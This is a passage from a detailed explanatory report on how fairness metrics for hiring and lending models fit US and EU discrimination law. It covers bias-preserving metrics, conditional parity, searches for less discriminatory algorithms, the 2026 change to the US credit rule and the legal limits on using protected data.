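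Weerts and colleagues doubt that developers can reduce legal compliance to a single metric or threshold. They want developers to ask why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right, and who should bear the costs of inequality. They illustrate the point with *YS v NK*, in which an Austrian cut to large pensions mainly affected men, because men had earned more. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought the cut needed less justification because it did not worsen the existing economic inequality between the sexes. Under this reasoning, a gap that hurts women could require a stronger justification than an equal gap that hurts men, and a metric that measures only the size of the gap cannot distinguish the two cases.

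Parity metrics also don't show how a developer should close a gap. In the licence example, the developer could equalise the overall pass rates by passing 50 more protected applicants or rejecting 100 more comparison applicants. Weerts and colleagues point out that the Court of Justice favours the first approach. In *Milkova* (2017), it held that people in the disadvantaged group should receive the same advantages as those in the favoured group, at least until new measures restore equal treatment.

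Both sides agree that the metric proposed by Wachter and colleagues cannot show whether a disparity is illegal or justified. Wachter and colleagues argue that it would at least give claimants and companies the same figures to work from, which would be useful in European courts, where judges have used statistics rarely and inconsistently.

### Do error-rate metrics preserve existing bias?

Equalized odds seems well suited to justification, since it allows pass rates to differ when the groups differ in how many people would do the job well. Wachter and colleagues object that the outcome it holds constant may itself reflect discrimination. They call a metric bias preserving if a perfect classifier, meaning a model that reproduces every recorded outcome, always satisfies it. For such a model Ŷ = Y, so in every group:

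P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = 1) = 1 and P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = 0) = 0

A model that exactly reproduces an employer's recorded decisions satisfies equalized odds measured against those decisions, regardless of how the employer made them. Suppose a biased employer had hired 40% of comparison applicants and 20% of equally capable protected applicants. A model that copied these decisions would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity, with an impact ratio of 0.5.

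Wachter and colleagues classified 20 metrics from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias preserving, including equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected characteristic. Bias-preserving metrics can also carry over bias that is less obvious in the records. For example, an employer might train a model on who passed probation, but some people may have failed because of a hostile workplace.

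They also argue that, in areas with known past discrimination, a developer who chooses a bias-preserving metric effectively gives claimants initial evidence of discrimination, which the deployer must then rebut. The mathematics alone does not establish this. A claimant would normally need to show that the model put a group at a disadvantage, and a model tuned for equalized odds might not do so. Choosing that metric would still look careless if the developer knew the records were biased.

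The objection has less force when the recorded outcome is reliable. Weerts and colleagues describe a Dutch student's complaint that exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. In a 2022 interim decision, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that her experience, together with research showing that face recognition has unequal error rates, was enough to require the university to disprove discrimination. In 2023 it accepted the university's evidence that the software had not disadvantaged her. Error rates were the right thing to compare because nobody disputed who she was, whereas it is much harder to record without bias whether someone is a good employee.

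Demographic parity has risks too. Wachter and colleagues warn that a lender that enforced it without considering people's incomes might lend to people who could not repay, bankrupting more people in the disadvantaged group.

### The case for equal predictive values

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) defends one of the metrics that Wachter and colleagues call bias preserving. He argues that the only formal criterion for procedural fairness is that a model's predictions should be equally reliable in every group. In hiring, the proportion of passed applicants who would do the job well should be the same in every group, and so should the proportion of rejected applicants who would not. The licence model satisfies both conditions.

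Hinsch first argues that error rates are a poor guide to individual decisions, because the employer sees the model's prediction but does not know which applicants would do the job well. When the model rejects someone, the chance that it is wrong is 30% in both groups. Error rates count only applicants who would do the job well, of whom the model rejects 36% in the comparison group and 47% in the protected group.

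He also argues that a gap in error rates need not indicate unfairness. In the example, the gap arises because 50% of comparison applicants and 45% of protected applicants would do the job well. When base rates differ and predictions are equally reliable for both groups, error rates must differ too. In his view, the gap indicates unfair treatment only if the predictions are also less reliable for one group.

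The hardest case for his view is someone who knows more than the decision-maker. Hinsch imagines an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb. This passenger's concern is how often the screening system flags innocent people, and he would reasonably object if the rate were higher for people of his background. Hinsch replies that security staff cannot always be expected to act on what passengers know about themselves. He adds that a bank may know more than its customers about whether they will repay. This reply is more convincing for loans than for jobs, where a capable applicant may have good reason to trust her own judgment about her work.

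His account has some support in American testing rules. The Uniform Guidelines treat a selection procedure as potentially unfair if one group scores lower and the gap does not reflect a difference in job performance. This standard resembles calibration, but the Guidelines make it part of validation, and it does not replace the employer's duty to investigate alternatives.

In the same example, a cruder model that passed everyone with a licence and nobody else would also satisfy Hinsch's criterion, because in each group 60% of those passed and 35% of those rejected would do the job well. But its impact ratio would be 0.67, and its choices would be less reliable than the original model's. Equal predictive values alone would not rule it out. Hinsch also requires models to predict reasonably well, which might.

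Hinsch also assumes that the data are reliable and representative, which Wachter and colleagues dispute. He would let a model use gender as a predictor if it improved the predictions, although the law usually forbids this in hiring. His full account is closer to EU law than his metric is. He asks separately whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate and whether the results fit a just distribution across society. The first question resembles the final step in *CHEZ*, where the Court weighed the harm to residents against the electricity company's aims.

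He argues that if several conflicting metrics are equally valid, developers can choose whichever suits their economic interests, which he calls "fairness shopping". This concern applies to all the proposals. A single criterion would prevent fairness shopping, but developers could still choose which outcome to predict and which groups to compare.

### What happened when researchers tried conditioning

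In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained models under a demographic parity constraint and checked whether conditional disparity also improved. They used three datasets: COMPAS records on reoffending, US census records on income, and law school admissions. Each score below is a ratio in which 1 means parity between racial groups.

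| Data (factor held constant) | Demographic parity: before and after | Conditional score: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (previous convictions) | 0.72, 0.82 | 0.71, 0.57 |
| Census income (education) | 0.39, 0.73 | 0.07, 0.49 |
| Law school (grades) | 0.51, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.71 |

The constraint improved both demographic parity and the conditional score on the income and law school datasets, but on COMPAS it improved demographic parity and worsened the conditional score. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues concluded that decision-makers would have to choose between the two measures on COMPAS. The team chose the factors arbitrarily because it had no experts on the datasets to consult, so the results provide little evidence about which factors a court would accept.

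The COMPAS result is also hard to interpret because the two scores use different scales. The first divides one group's selection rate by the other's, while the second divides a group's share of the accepted by its share of the rejected. If 40 people pass in one group of 100 and 30 pass in another, the first score is 0.75 and the second, with nothing held constant, is 0.80. If 90 and 72 pass, the first rises to 0.80 and the second falls to 0.60. The scores can therefore move apart just because a model accepts more people. The method also always divides the smaller number by the larger, so a conditional score of 0.57 does not show which group is worse off, which a court would need to know first.

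*AI Fairness Compliance* (Calegari, 2025) reports differences instead of ratios, which avoids this second problem. Calegari trained a model to predict the grades of students at two Portuguese schools and tested 400 cutoffs. A cutoff counted as fair if the female share of students below it was within 20 percentage points of the female share above it. With nothing held constant, 15% of the cutoffs were fair. Holding study time constant raised this to 51%, while holding either parent's education constant lowered it to zero.

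She takes this as evidence that fairness assessments need context. It also shows how easily a developer could choose a context that gives the desired result. The fall to zero is puzzling, since there is no obvious reason for boys and girls at these schools to have differently educated parents. The test set had only about 195 students across five levels of parental education, so chance may explain much of the change.

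Calegari also studied pupils in the Canary Islands, with socio-economic status as the protected characteristic. The proportion of fair cutoffs rose from 84% to 91% when she held the mother's education constant, and to 93% with the father's. But at one cutoff she examined in detail, all but eight of the 2,688 pupils in one status group had mothers at the highest education level, so the comparison at the other three levels relied on just eight pupils from that group. When a factor overlaps this closely with a protected characteristic, holding it constant leaves few similar people to compare.

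Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, asked whether conditional demographic parity should be the "gold standard" and concluded that it might not be enough. Using the census data, they trained a model to equalise results between men and women in the same occupation. Overall, it predicted a high income for 28% of men and 24% of women. Among the 5% of people with the largest capital gains, a rough measure of wealth, the figures were 90% of men and 86% of women. Among everyone else, they were 24% and 22%. Their criticism is more moral than legal, since the EU directives do not protect socio-economic status, although some national laws do.

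Roy and colleagues suggest a new metric that also accounts for individual effort, using weekly working hours as an example measure. They say other measures are possible, and a developer in Europe would probably need one. In *Bilka*, the Court treated a rule that disadvantaged part-time workers as possible sex discrimination, so a developer could not assume that hours are neutral.

### May a developer hold the licence constant?

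Under business necessity, the answer depends first on whether anyone disputes the licence. If rejected applicants challenge the weight the model gives it, they would use the impact ratio of 0.75. Comparing only people with the same licence status would remove the effect they are complaining about before the employer had defended that weight. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court compared the shares of black and white men who had a diploma, not how employers treated black and white men with diplomas.

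If state law bars unlicensed people from the job and nobody challenges that rule, licensed applicants are the sensible group to compare. The Supreme Court said in *Hazelwood* that when a job requires special qualifications, comparisons with the general population may mean little. Among licensed applicants, the impact ratio is 1. But the argument does not fit the example as it stands, because the model also passes some unlicensed applicants.

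When the licence is in dispute, the employer must justify it before treating the disparity as explained. Under the strict reading in *Lanning*, the employer might have to prove that the weight on the licence reflects the minimum needed for the job. Under *Bew*, showing that the licence is related to job performance could be enough. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would presume that common requirements are job related, so in practice an employer might hold a common licence constant almost from the start. A claimant could still propose an alternative, such as a practical test of the same skill.

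Conditional demographic parity also doesn't limit how much weight the model gives the licence. If the developer changed the model to pass 60% of licence holders and nobody else, pass rates would still match among people with the same licence status, but the overall impact ratio would fall to 0.67. A court could accept that the licence is relevant and still find that the model gives it too much weight.

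The reasonable factor defence makes it easier to hold the licence constant. Suppose the protected group is workers over 40, many of whom trained before the licence existed. Current employees seeking promotion could still use the overall ratio of 0.75 to show a disparity. The employer could then defend the licence requirement by proving only that it was a reasonable way to choose people for the job. But under the EEOC's regulation, it also matters whether the employer assessed the effect on older workers, so a developer should calculate the overall ratio even if the conditional one is likely to decide the case.

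In disability cases, holding a requirement such as a driving licence constant can exclude the person the law protects. Suppose a job involves visiting customers, the model favours people with a licence, and an applicant cannot hold one because she has epilepsy. Comparing disabled and non-disabled drivers would not show how the model treats her. She could bring a claim without proving any group disparity, and the employer's defence would fail if she could do the work with a reasonable accommodation, such as travelling by taxi.

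Under EU law, if the applicants challenge the licence requirement, its effect counts in the first comparison between the groups. In *Kalliri* (2017), the police height case, the Court of Justice did not limit its comparison to men and women of the same height. Following *Seymour-Smith*, a court might compare the share of each group that has the licence, 60% and 40%, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If it compared the model's decisions instead, the ratio would be 0.75.

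The employer may then hold the licence constant only if favouring licence holders passes the proportionality test. In *Kalliri*, the Court suggested that tests of physical ability could replace the height rule, and a test of the licensed skill might likewise replace the preference for licence holders. If the employer's justification succeeds, the conditional figure of zero describes the remaining disparity, as Wachter and colleagues propose.

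### The risks of conditioning on too much or too little

Conditioning on too much can hide the practice that caused the disparity. Suppose a police force rejects everyone shorter than 1.70 metres and accepts half of the men and half of the women at every other height. Men and women of the same height would have equal acceptance rates, so the conditional disparity would be zero even though the height rule excluded most women. Holding managers' ratings constant has a similar effect if the managers were biased. The model might treat people with the same rating equally, but women could still have lower ratings than they deserved.

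Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers might deliberately choose favourable factors. They recommend publishing the factors alongside the results so that regulators and the people affected can challenge them. Publishing the overall disparity as well would show each factor's effect. A report on the licence model that gave only the conditional figure would be accurate, but it would omit the disparity that a court would probably examine first.

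Conditioning on too few variables can make a justified requirement look like bias. In the Berkeley admissions data, women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. In the department with the largest gap, the university admitted 82% of women and 62% of men. To equalise its overall admission rates, it would have had to favour women further in at least some departments.

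The department is easier to defend as a factor than the licence because applicants chose which department to apply to, whereas the employer chose to reward the licence. This distinction helps but doesn't settle the matter, because the university decided how many places each department offered, and someone could challenge that decision separately. Before holding a factor constant, a developer should ask who controls it and whether the claimant is challenging it.

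### Why reasonable accommodation has no equivalent among group metrics

Group metrics use a table of people's groups, the decisions about them and sometimes their later performance or other characteristics. Two employers could have identical tables even if only one had broken the law. Suppose each gives the insurer's timed test and rejects the applicant with a tremor. The first employer offered her extra time, which she declined, while the second refused her request for it. Every group metric would be the same for both employers, but only the second would have failed to provide reasonable accommodation.

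The accommodation claim depends on the difference between Ŷᵢ(t), the decision applicant i would receive after the usual test, and Ŷᵢ(a), the decision the same applicant would receive after the adjusted test. A group table normally contains only Ŷᵢ(t). Holding more factors constant does not help, because the comparison is still with other people who took the usual test.

Metrics designed for individuals come closer to the legal duty but still differ from it. Counterfactual fairness, as Weerts and colleagues describe it, tests whether the prediction would change if the person had belonged to a different group. Here, that means comparing the applicant's prediction with the one she would get without a tremor, whereas an accommodation changes the test and leaves her disability as it is. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, with similarity usually judged by the information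 in the model. Because her score resembles those of less capable applicants, treating her like them would satisfy the metric but repeat the mistake.

These metrics also don't measure the cost of an accommodation. An adjustment that a large insurer must provide might be an undue hardship for a small shop using the same model. A developer can make accommodation easier by building in common adjustments and recording how the deployer answers each request. It could also report the percentage of requests granted, but a high percentage would not justify wrongly refusing any one request.

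## How much accuracy must a developer give up for a smaller disparity?

Neither US nor EU discrimination law gives a figure. The EU's proportionality test and strict readings of business necessity may require an employer to accept a small loss of accuracy, while the most lenient US standard would require almost none. The loss is often small in practice, because a developer can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but select different proportions of each group. US lenders have the longest experience of searching for such models, although in 2026 a federal rule removed one of their main legal reasons to do so.

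In the licence example, suppose the employer starts to accept a licence earned after hiring:

| | Original model | Later licence accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group: passed | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Protected group: passed | 150 of 500 (30%) | 170 of 500 (34%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Proportion of those passed who would do the job well | 80% | 79% |
| Correct decisions about all applicants | 74% | 74% |

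The loss depends on how the employer measures accuracy. The original model passes 550 people, of whom 440 would do the job well. The new one passes 570, of whom about 450 would. The success rate among those passed falls from 80% to about 79%. Overall accuracy stays the same, because the new model makes about ten more mistaken selections and ten fewer mistaken rejections.

### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

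Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as which past records to use and which random numbers to start from. Different choices can produce models that make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. The Rashomon set is all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best one.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated what it costs to change a single decision. Let p be an applicant's chance of doing the job well, given the information the model has. The most accurate model passes everyone whose p is above 0.5. Reversing its decision about one person adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes. Passing someone with a 45% chance of success costs a tenth of a mistake, while passing someone with a 10% chance costs eight-tenths. With N applicants and a tolerance of ε, a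 model is in the Rashomon set if:

(1/N) × Σ |2pᵢ − 1| ≤ ε

The sum covers everyone for whom the model's decision differs from the best model's. A model can therefore change many borderline decisions with little loss of accuracy. If most of the people it newly passes belong to one group, the disparity will change much more than the accuracy.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) measured this variation with public data on income, employment and mortgages. For each dataset and each of three common types of model, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The highest and lowest disparities between white people and everyone else were often about 20% apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The largest trade-off was for one type of model trained on the mortgage data, where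 choosing the model with the lowest disparity might reduce accuracy by about 5%. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and the researchers expect models trained on that much data to vary less.

### How developers search

The simplest search is to retrain the same type of model many times and choose the version with the smallest disparity. A developer can also remove or redefine inputs, as the employer does by accepting a later licence. Another method penalises disparity during training, as Agarwal and colleagues do, but keeps the size of the penalty fixed. The developer can train models with penalties of several sizes to see how much accuracy they lose for each reduction in disparity.

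Exact search is possible for some simple models. In 2024, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun developed a method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and select people whose total exceeds a cutoff. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024), the method uses a mixed-integer program and limits both false positives and false negatives. Some of the unknowns in such a program must be whole numbers, such as 1 for selecting a person and 0 for rejecting them. If the software solves the problem fully, the result proves that no other linear model within those limits has a smaller disparity on that dataset, which retraining cannot prove.

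Laufer and colleagues tested how well retraining works. They generated up to 100 candidate models at a time, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and checked it on another. The table gives the average changes compared with a typical candidate for an income dataset. Utility is a score that rewards correct selections and penalises mistaken ones.

| Model | What varied | Change in disparity | Change in utility |
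|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −0.045 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −0.017 | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −0.010 | +0.012 |

For the random forest, which combines many decision trees, the search reduced disparity and increased utility. For logistic regression, utility fell slightly more than disparity did. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the disparity was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

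A deliberate search can reduce the disparity much more than random sampling. Dai and colleagues ranked people by how much accuracy would be lost if their decision were reversed, then reversed the decisions with the smallest losses until the disparity disappeared. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on the German credit data and on a set of health records, and by slightly over two points on the income data. Random sampling gave mixed results. On the German data, a lucky draw could cut the disparity by 46% with a two-point tolerance for lost accuracy.

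A developer should not expect to match these figures, which show only what is possible in principle. Dai and colleagues considered every possible list of decisions, including many that no ordinary model would produce. Their deliberate search also uses people's group membership to choose which decisions to change, and American lawyers disagree about when developers may do that.

### Can a developer show that a disparity is unavoidable?

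In the licence example, even a perfectly accurate model would pass 50% of comparison applicants but only 45% of protected applicants. Equalising the rates with the fewest errors would mean passing another 25 protected applicants who would not do the job well.

Laufer and colleagues worked out when this conflict begins. They define utility as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ represents the relative cost of a mistaken selection. A selection rule with no disparity and at least the same utility exists if the original model's utility is no higher than:

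U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates (BR₁ and BR₂), and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not do the job well. With λ = 1, the licence example gives 1 − 0.645 × 0.05, or about 0.97, while the original model scores 0.46. The employer therefore cannot defend its disparity just by saying that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict.

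The proof assumes full knowledge of who would succeed, so the theorem doesn't show that the employer could find the better rule. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case efficiently. But with full information about the population, a developer can efficiently find a rule that comes very close. The difficulty of finding the very best rule is therefore a weak justification for missing a large improvement.

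### Why the law needs a standard of reasonableness

Laufer and colleagues show why a court can't compare two models just by measuring their accuracy and disparity. A claimant could propose a rule that selects everyone in the old data who succeeded and every applicant in the new data. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless to the employer. A complex model that memorises its training data can have the same flaw in a less obvious form. Developers detect this by testing models on held-back data, but by the time of a lawsuit, the claimant may have used all the available data to build the alternative.

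They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to consider whether the alternative is much more complex than the original and whether there are enough data to support it.

An employer might choose between two models that look identical, then learn from a year of applications that the rejected model would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should judge the employer's past conduct on the data available before it chose, although the court might use the newer data to decide which model the employer should adopt next.

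Their experiments support this distinction. On the income data, the model with the smallest disparity in the first test also had the smallest in the final test between 30% and 73% of the time. On the German data, this happened less than 2% of the time, compared with 1% for picking one of the 100 candidates at random. Even a careful developer will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues doubt that courts should penalise developers for this. A developer who rejected a model despite clear evidence that it was better would have a much weaker excuse.

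The definition still doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use. The later licence meets the definition if the court counts correct decisions about all applicants, but not if the court counts only success among the applicants who passed.

### When can a developer stop searching?

Another round of training might always find a better model, so critics worry that a duty to search for one would never end. Hays and colleagues propose that the developer stop when the next model's expected reduction in disparity falls below a threshold, γ. This threshold is the cost of training another model divided by the value the developer places on reducing the disparity by one unit.

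The developer does not know the expected improvement but can calculate an upper limit after t models, where t is greater than 1:

limit = U × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

U is the smallest disparity found so far. The term in square brackets is an upper bound on the chance that the next model will improve on it, and δ is the accepted risk that this bound is wrong. If U is 6 percentage points and δ is 0.05, the next model should reduce the disparity by at most 0.68 points on average after 60 models, and by at most 0.11 points after 500.

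This limit is conservative. After about 60 models in the experiments, and sometimes after fewer than ten, each new model reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Following the rule usually meant training tens of models more than necessary, and even more on the mortgage data. Computing for about four million small models cost an estimated $165, though a large lender's models would cost far more to train.

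The rule certifies only the kind of search the developer chose. An employer could retrain its hiring model any number of times without discovering the later licence, because retraining does not change which licences count. Hays and colleagues accept that a regulator could fault a developer for putting too much effort into retraining and too little into other changes.

US law sets no clear limit on how much a search may cost. Hays and colleagues cite the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which said in 2020 that companies need not accept alternatives with "materially greater costs". In 2023, it said that some extra cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. Both statements concern the cost of adopting an alternative, which may be quite different from the cost of finding one.

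### Can a claimant find an alternative without the company's data?

Title VII expects the claimant to prove that an alternative exists, but claimants rarely have the model, its training data or the computing power to build a rival. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, suggest estimating what a large model could achieve by training small ones. They assume that the lowest possible loss, a measure of prediction error, has two parts:

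lowest loss = B(model size, amount of data) + h(disparity)

B falls as the model and its training data grow, while h describes the trade-off between loss and disparity in that population. The claimant trains small models with different penalties on disparity, fits a curve to the best results, and adjusts B to the size of the company's model. If the company's model has a much larger disparity than the curve predicts for the same loss, a better model probably exists. The claimant would need the test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the company's model and its training set.

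The formula has seven constants, so Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough to fit it. Their own tests used 100 penalty settings with three runs each. Those tests used only synthetic data, and several different curves fitted the same results, so a company's expert would have plenty to challenge. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a court might not accept such an estimate as proof, but suggest it could support a request for more of the company's data, which seems the more realistic use for now.

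### Would the law require the later licence?

The answer depends on who has to prove what, and on whether the employer may refuse an alternative that is slightly worse:

| Standard | Must the employer accept the later licence? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Race: strict business necessity, as in *Lanning* | Probably | The employer would struggle to show that successful work requires a licence before hiring |
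| Race: usual alternatives step | Quite possibly | The claimant can argue that the two models serve the employer almost equally well |
| Race: Office of Legal Counsel | Probably not | Reasonable doubts about cost or effectiveness favour the employer |
| Age: reasonable factor | Probably not | Preferring people who already have a licence is reasonable, even if another policy would do less harm |
| Disability: reasonable accommodation | Not for everyone | An applicant whose disability delayed the licence might be entitled to more time |
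| EU: proportionality | Probably | The employer must show why it needs the licence before hiring |

The usual alternatives step is the hardest to predict. The claimant would point out that the two models are equally accurate overall and that a one-point difference in success is hard to detect. With 550 hires and a true success rate of 80%, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 1.7 points. The Uniform Guidelines would support this argument, because their test is whether two procedures are "substantially equally valid".

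The employer's best reply is that the success rate leaves out some costs. New employees might need supervision until they qualify, and some might never pass the licensing exam. If these costs are substantial, the alternative is not really as effective. But the objection would be much weaker if the employer already gives new employees time to complete other training.

In the EU, the answer depends largely on how the employer describes its aim. If it wants people who can do the job, a success rate of 79% probably meets that aim about as well as 80%. If it wants the most productive workforce possible, even a slightly lower success rate could make the alternative inadequate. A court could still follow *CHEZ* and ask whether one extra percentage point of success justifies excluding 20 more people from the protected group.

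The employer would still face legal risk after adopting the alternative. The new impact ratio satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the gap in pass rates is still 2.3 standard deviations, so a court could find that a disparity remains and ask the employer to justify it.

### How lenders search

Lenders have dealt with these questions longer than most employers have. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in any kind of credit. Financial regulators inspect lenders routinely, while the EEOC mostly waits for workers to complain.

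Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Everyone interviewed at an institution covered by these laws described a team responsible for fair lending. Many lenders searched for an alternative when a model had a disparate impact by their own measures. Most used drop-one analysis, which retrains the model without each input in turn. A few trained thousands of models and chose the least discriminatory one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's.

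Drop-one analysis tests a narrow set of alternatives. It can show that removing the licence from a hiring model would reduce the disparity, but it does not test a rule that accepts a licence obtained later. It can also miss improvements that depend on changing two inputs at once.

Lenders had no agreed limit on how much accuracy they would give up. The fair lending and modelling teams negotiated over each model, and business managers usually made the final decision. Some modellers refused any loss. One outside specialist described colleagues who would not accept a score of 0.49 instead of 0.5 on a standard measure of performance. The same specialist asked why lenders would let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A claimant could ask the same question in court, because a lender's tolerance for ordinary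 decline is evidence of how much accuracy the business needs.

Other lenders avoided the search by deciding that the disparity was already justified. One compared its model's predicted default rates for each group with past rates, and treated the model as low risk if it did not increase the difference between groups. This test resembles the equal predictive values that Hinsch defends, and is open to the same objection that past records may reflect discrimination. It also does not show whether an equally accurate model would approve more people from the disadvantaged group.

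Regulators had more influence on the searches than lawsuits did. One lawyer said their institution searched and kept records mainly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam". Another participant said lenders mostly tested for race and sex disparities because regulators seemed satisfied with that, even though the law covers other characteristics. People who agree to discuss fair lending may work for unusually careful lenders, so the typical search could be weaker than the interviews suggest.

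Independent monitors can also examine a lender's model. The online lender Upstart had such a monitor, and *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) cites the monitor's four reports.

### The 2026 credit rule

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation previously recognised an "effects test". If a lender's policy had a disparate impact, the lender had to show that the policy met a legitimate business need and that less harmful means could not reasonably meet that need as well. In 2023, the agency called on lenders to search for less discriminatory models.

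The CFPB reversed its position in a rule published on 22 April 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule took effect on 21 July and states that the Act does not authorise disparate impact liability. It still bars lenders from designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies to favour or disadvantage people with a protected characteristic. A lender therefore cannot use postcodes to deliberately exclude black borrowers, but the regulation no longer requires it to replace a model that excludes them unintentionally.

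A lender that relies on the rule could still lose a private lawsuit, because under *Loper Bright* judges decide what the Act means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act prohibits disparate impact.

At least two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development groups filed the second on 29 October in federal court in Massachusetts (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Their suit also challenges new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a rule, so lenders can follow the new version unless a court blocks it.

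### What housing and state law still require

The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that people can bring disparate impact claims under that Act. A mortgage lender may therefore still have to justify a racial disparity and answer a claim that a better model was available.

The Fair Housing Act does not cover ordinary credit cards or car loans, and it does not prohibit age discrimination. If courts accept the CFPB's reading, an older applicant harmed by a neutral mortgage model would have no disparate impact claim under either Act.

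State law may fill some of these gaps. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections, including those for lending and housing, remain enforceable. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that they promised to keep enforcing these protections.

New Jersey's especially broad disparate impact rules took effect in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, has sued to block them. Its lawyers call them the "most expansive and aggressive" in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The group's main argument is that the rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).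 The Office of Legal Counsel made a similar argument about Title VII.

The research on model searches weakens that argument in one respect. A lender can retrain a model without using anyone's race and then compare the finished versions, as Laufer and colleagues did. The chosen model then doesn't use race in individual decisions, but the lender still needs data or estimates of applicants' race to compare the versions, and it chooses among them partly by their results for each racial group.

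### Do lenders still search?

Black and colleagues conducted their interviews before the CFPB finished its rule, so their findings describe the earlier system. The findings still give good reason to expect fewer searches. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Participants also said inspections mattered more than lawsuits. Cooley reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending inspections.

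Searching for a model with a smaller disparity can also create legal risks. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that a company could face more liability if it tests when the law doesn't require it. A lender that finds an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity and rejects it creates evidence that a claimant could use in a state or housing case. That evidence might even suggest that the lender intended the disparity, and intentional discrimination remains unlawful under the CFPB's rule.

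The incentives now vary by loan type and state. A mortgage lender in New Jersey has strong reasons to keep searching, because both housing law and state rules could make it liable. A credit card company operating only in states without such rules has much less reason to search, unless it expects the courts to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

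## May a developer use race, age or disability to correct a model?

A developer may usually use protected data to find a disparity, but the legal limits on reducing it depend on the method and the characteristic. In the United States, employers may not set different pass marks by race or sex, and lawyers disagree about whether race may influence a model's training. But federal law lets employers openly favour older or disabled applicants. EU law allows preferences for disadvantaged groups only within narrow limits. Since July 2026, however, it has let more companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

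### Four uses of protected data

In the licence example, the employer could use applicants' race in four ways:

- Measuring: it records that 40% of comparison applicants pass and 30% of protected applicants do.
- Choosing between models: it trains several versions without race, then picks the one that accepts a later licence because it passes 34% of the protected group.
- Training with a constraint: it uses race during training to adjust the weights on the licence and other inputs, but the finished model scores everyone by the same formula and never receives anyone's race.
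- Different thresholds: it requires 70 points from comparison applicants and 65 from protected applicants.

Only setting different thresholds for different races makes an applicant's result depend directly on their own race. Some constraint methods also require each applicant's group when the model makes its decisions, and a court would probably treat those methods like different thresholds.

| Use | US: race and sex | US: age and disability | EU |
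|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Generally accepted, though federal agencies now discourage it | Accepted, but employers can rarely ask applicants about disability | Accepted where data protection law allows it |
| Choosing between models | Probably lawful before use, but the Justice Department's reasoning threatens it | Lawful if it favours older or disabled people | Probably lawful |
| Training with a constraint | Contested | Lawful if it favours older or disabled people | Contested |
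| Different thresholds | Unlawful for employment tests | Lawful under federal law if they favour older or disabled people | Usually unlawful |

### The ban on adjusting scores

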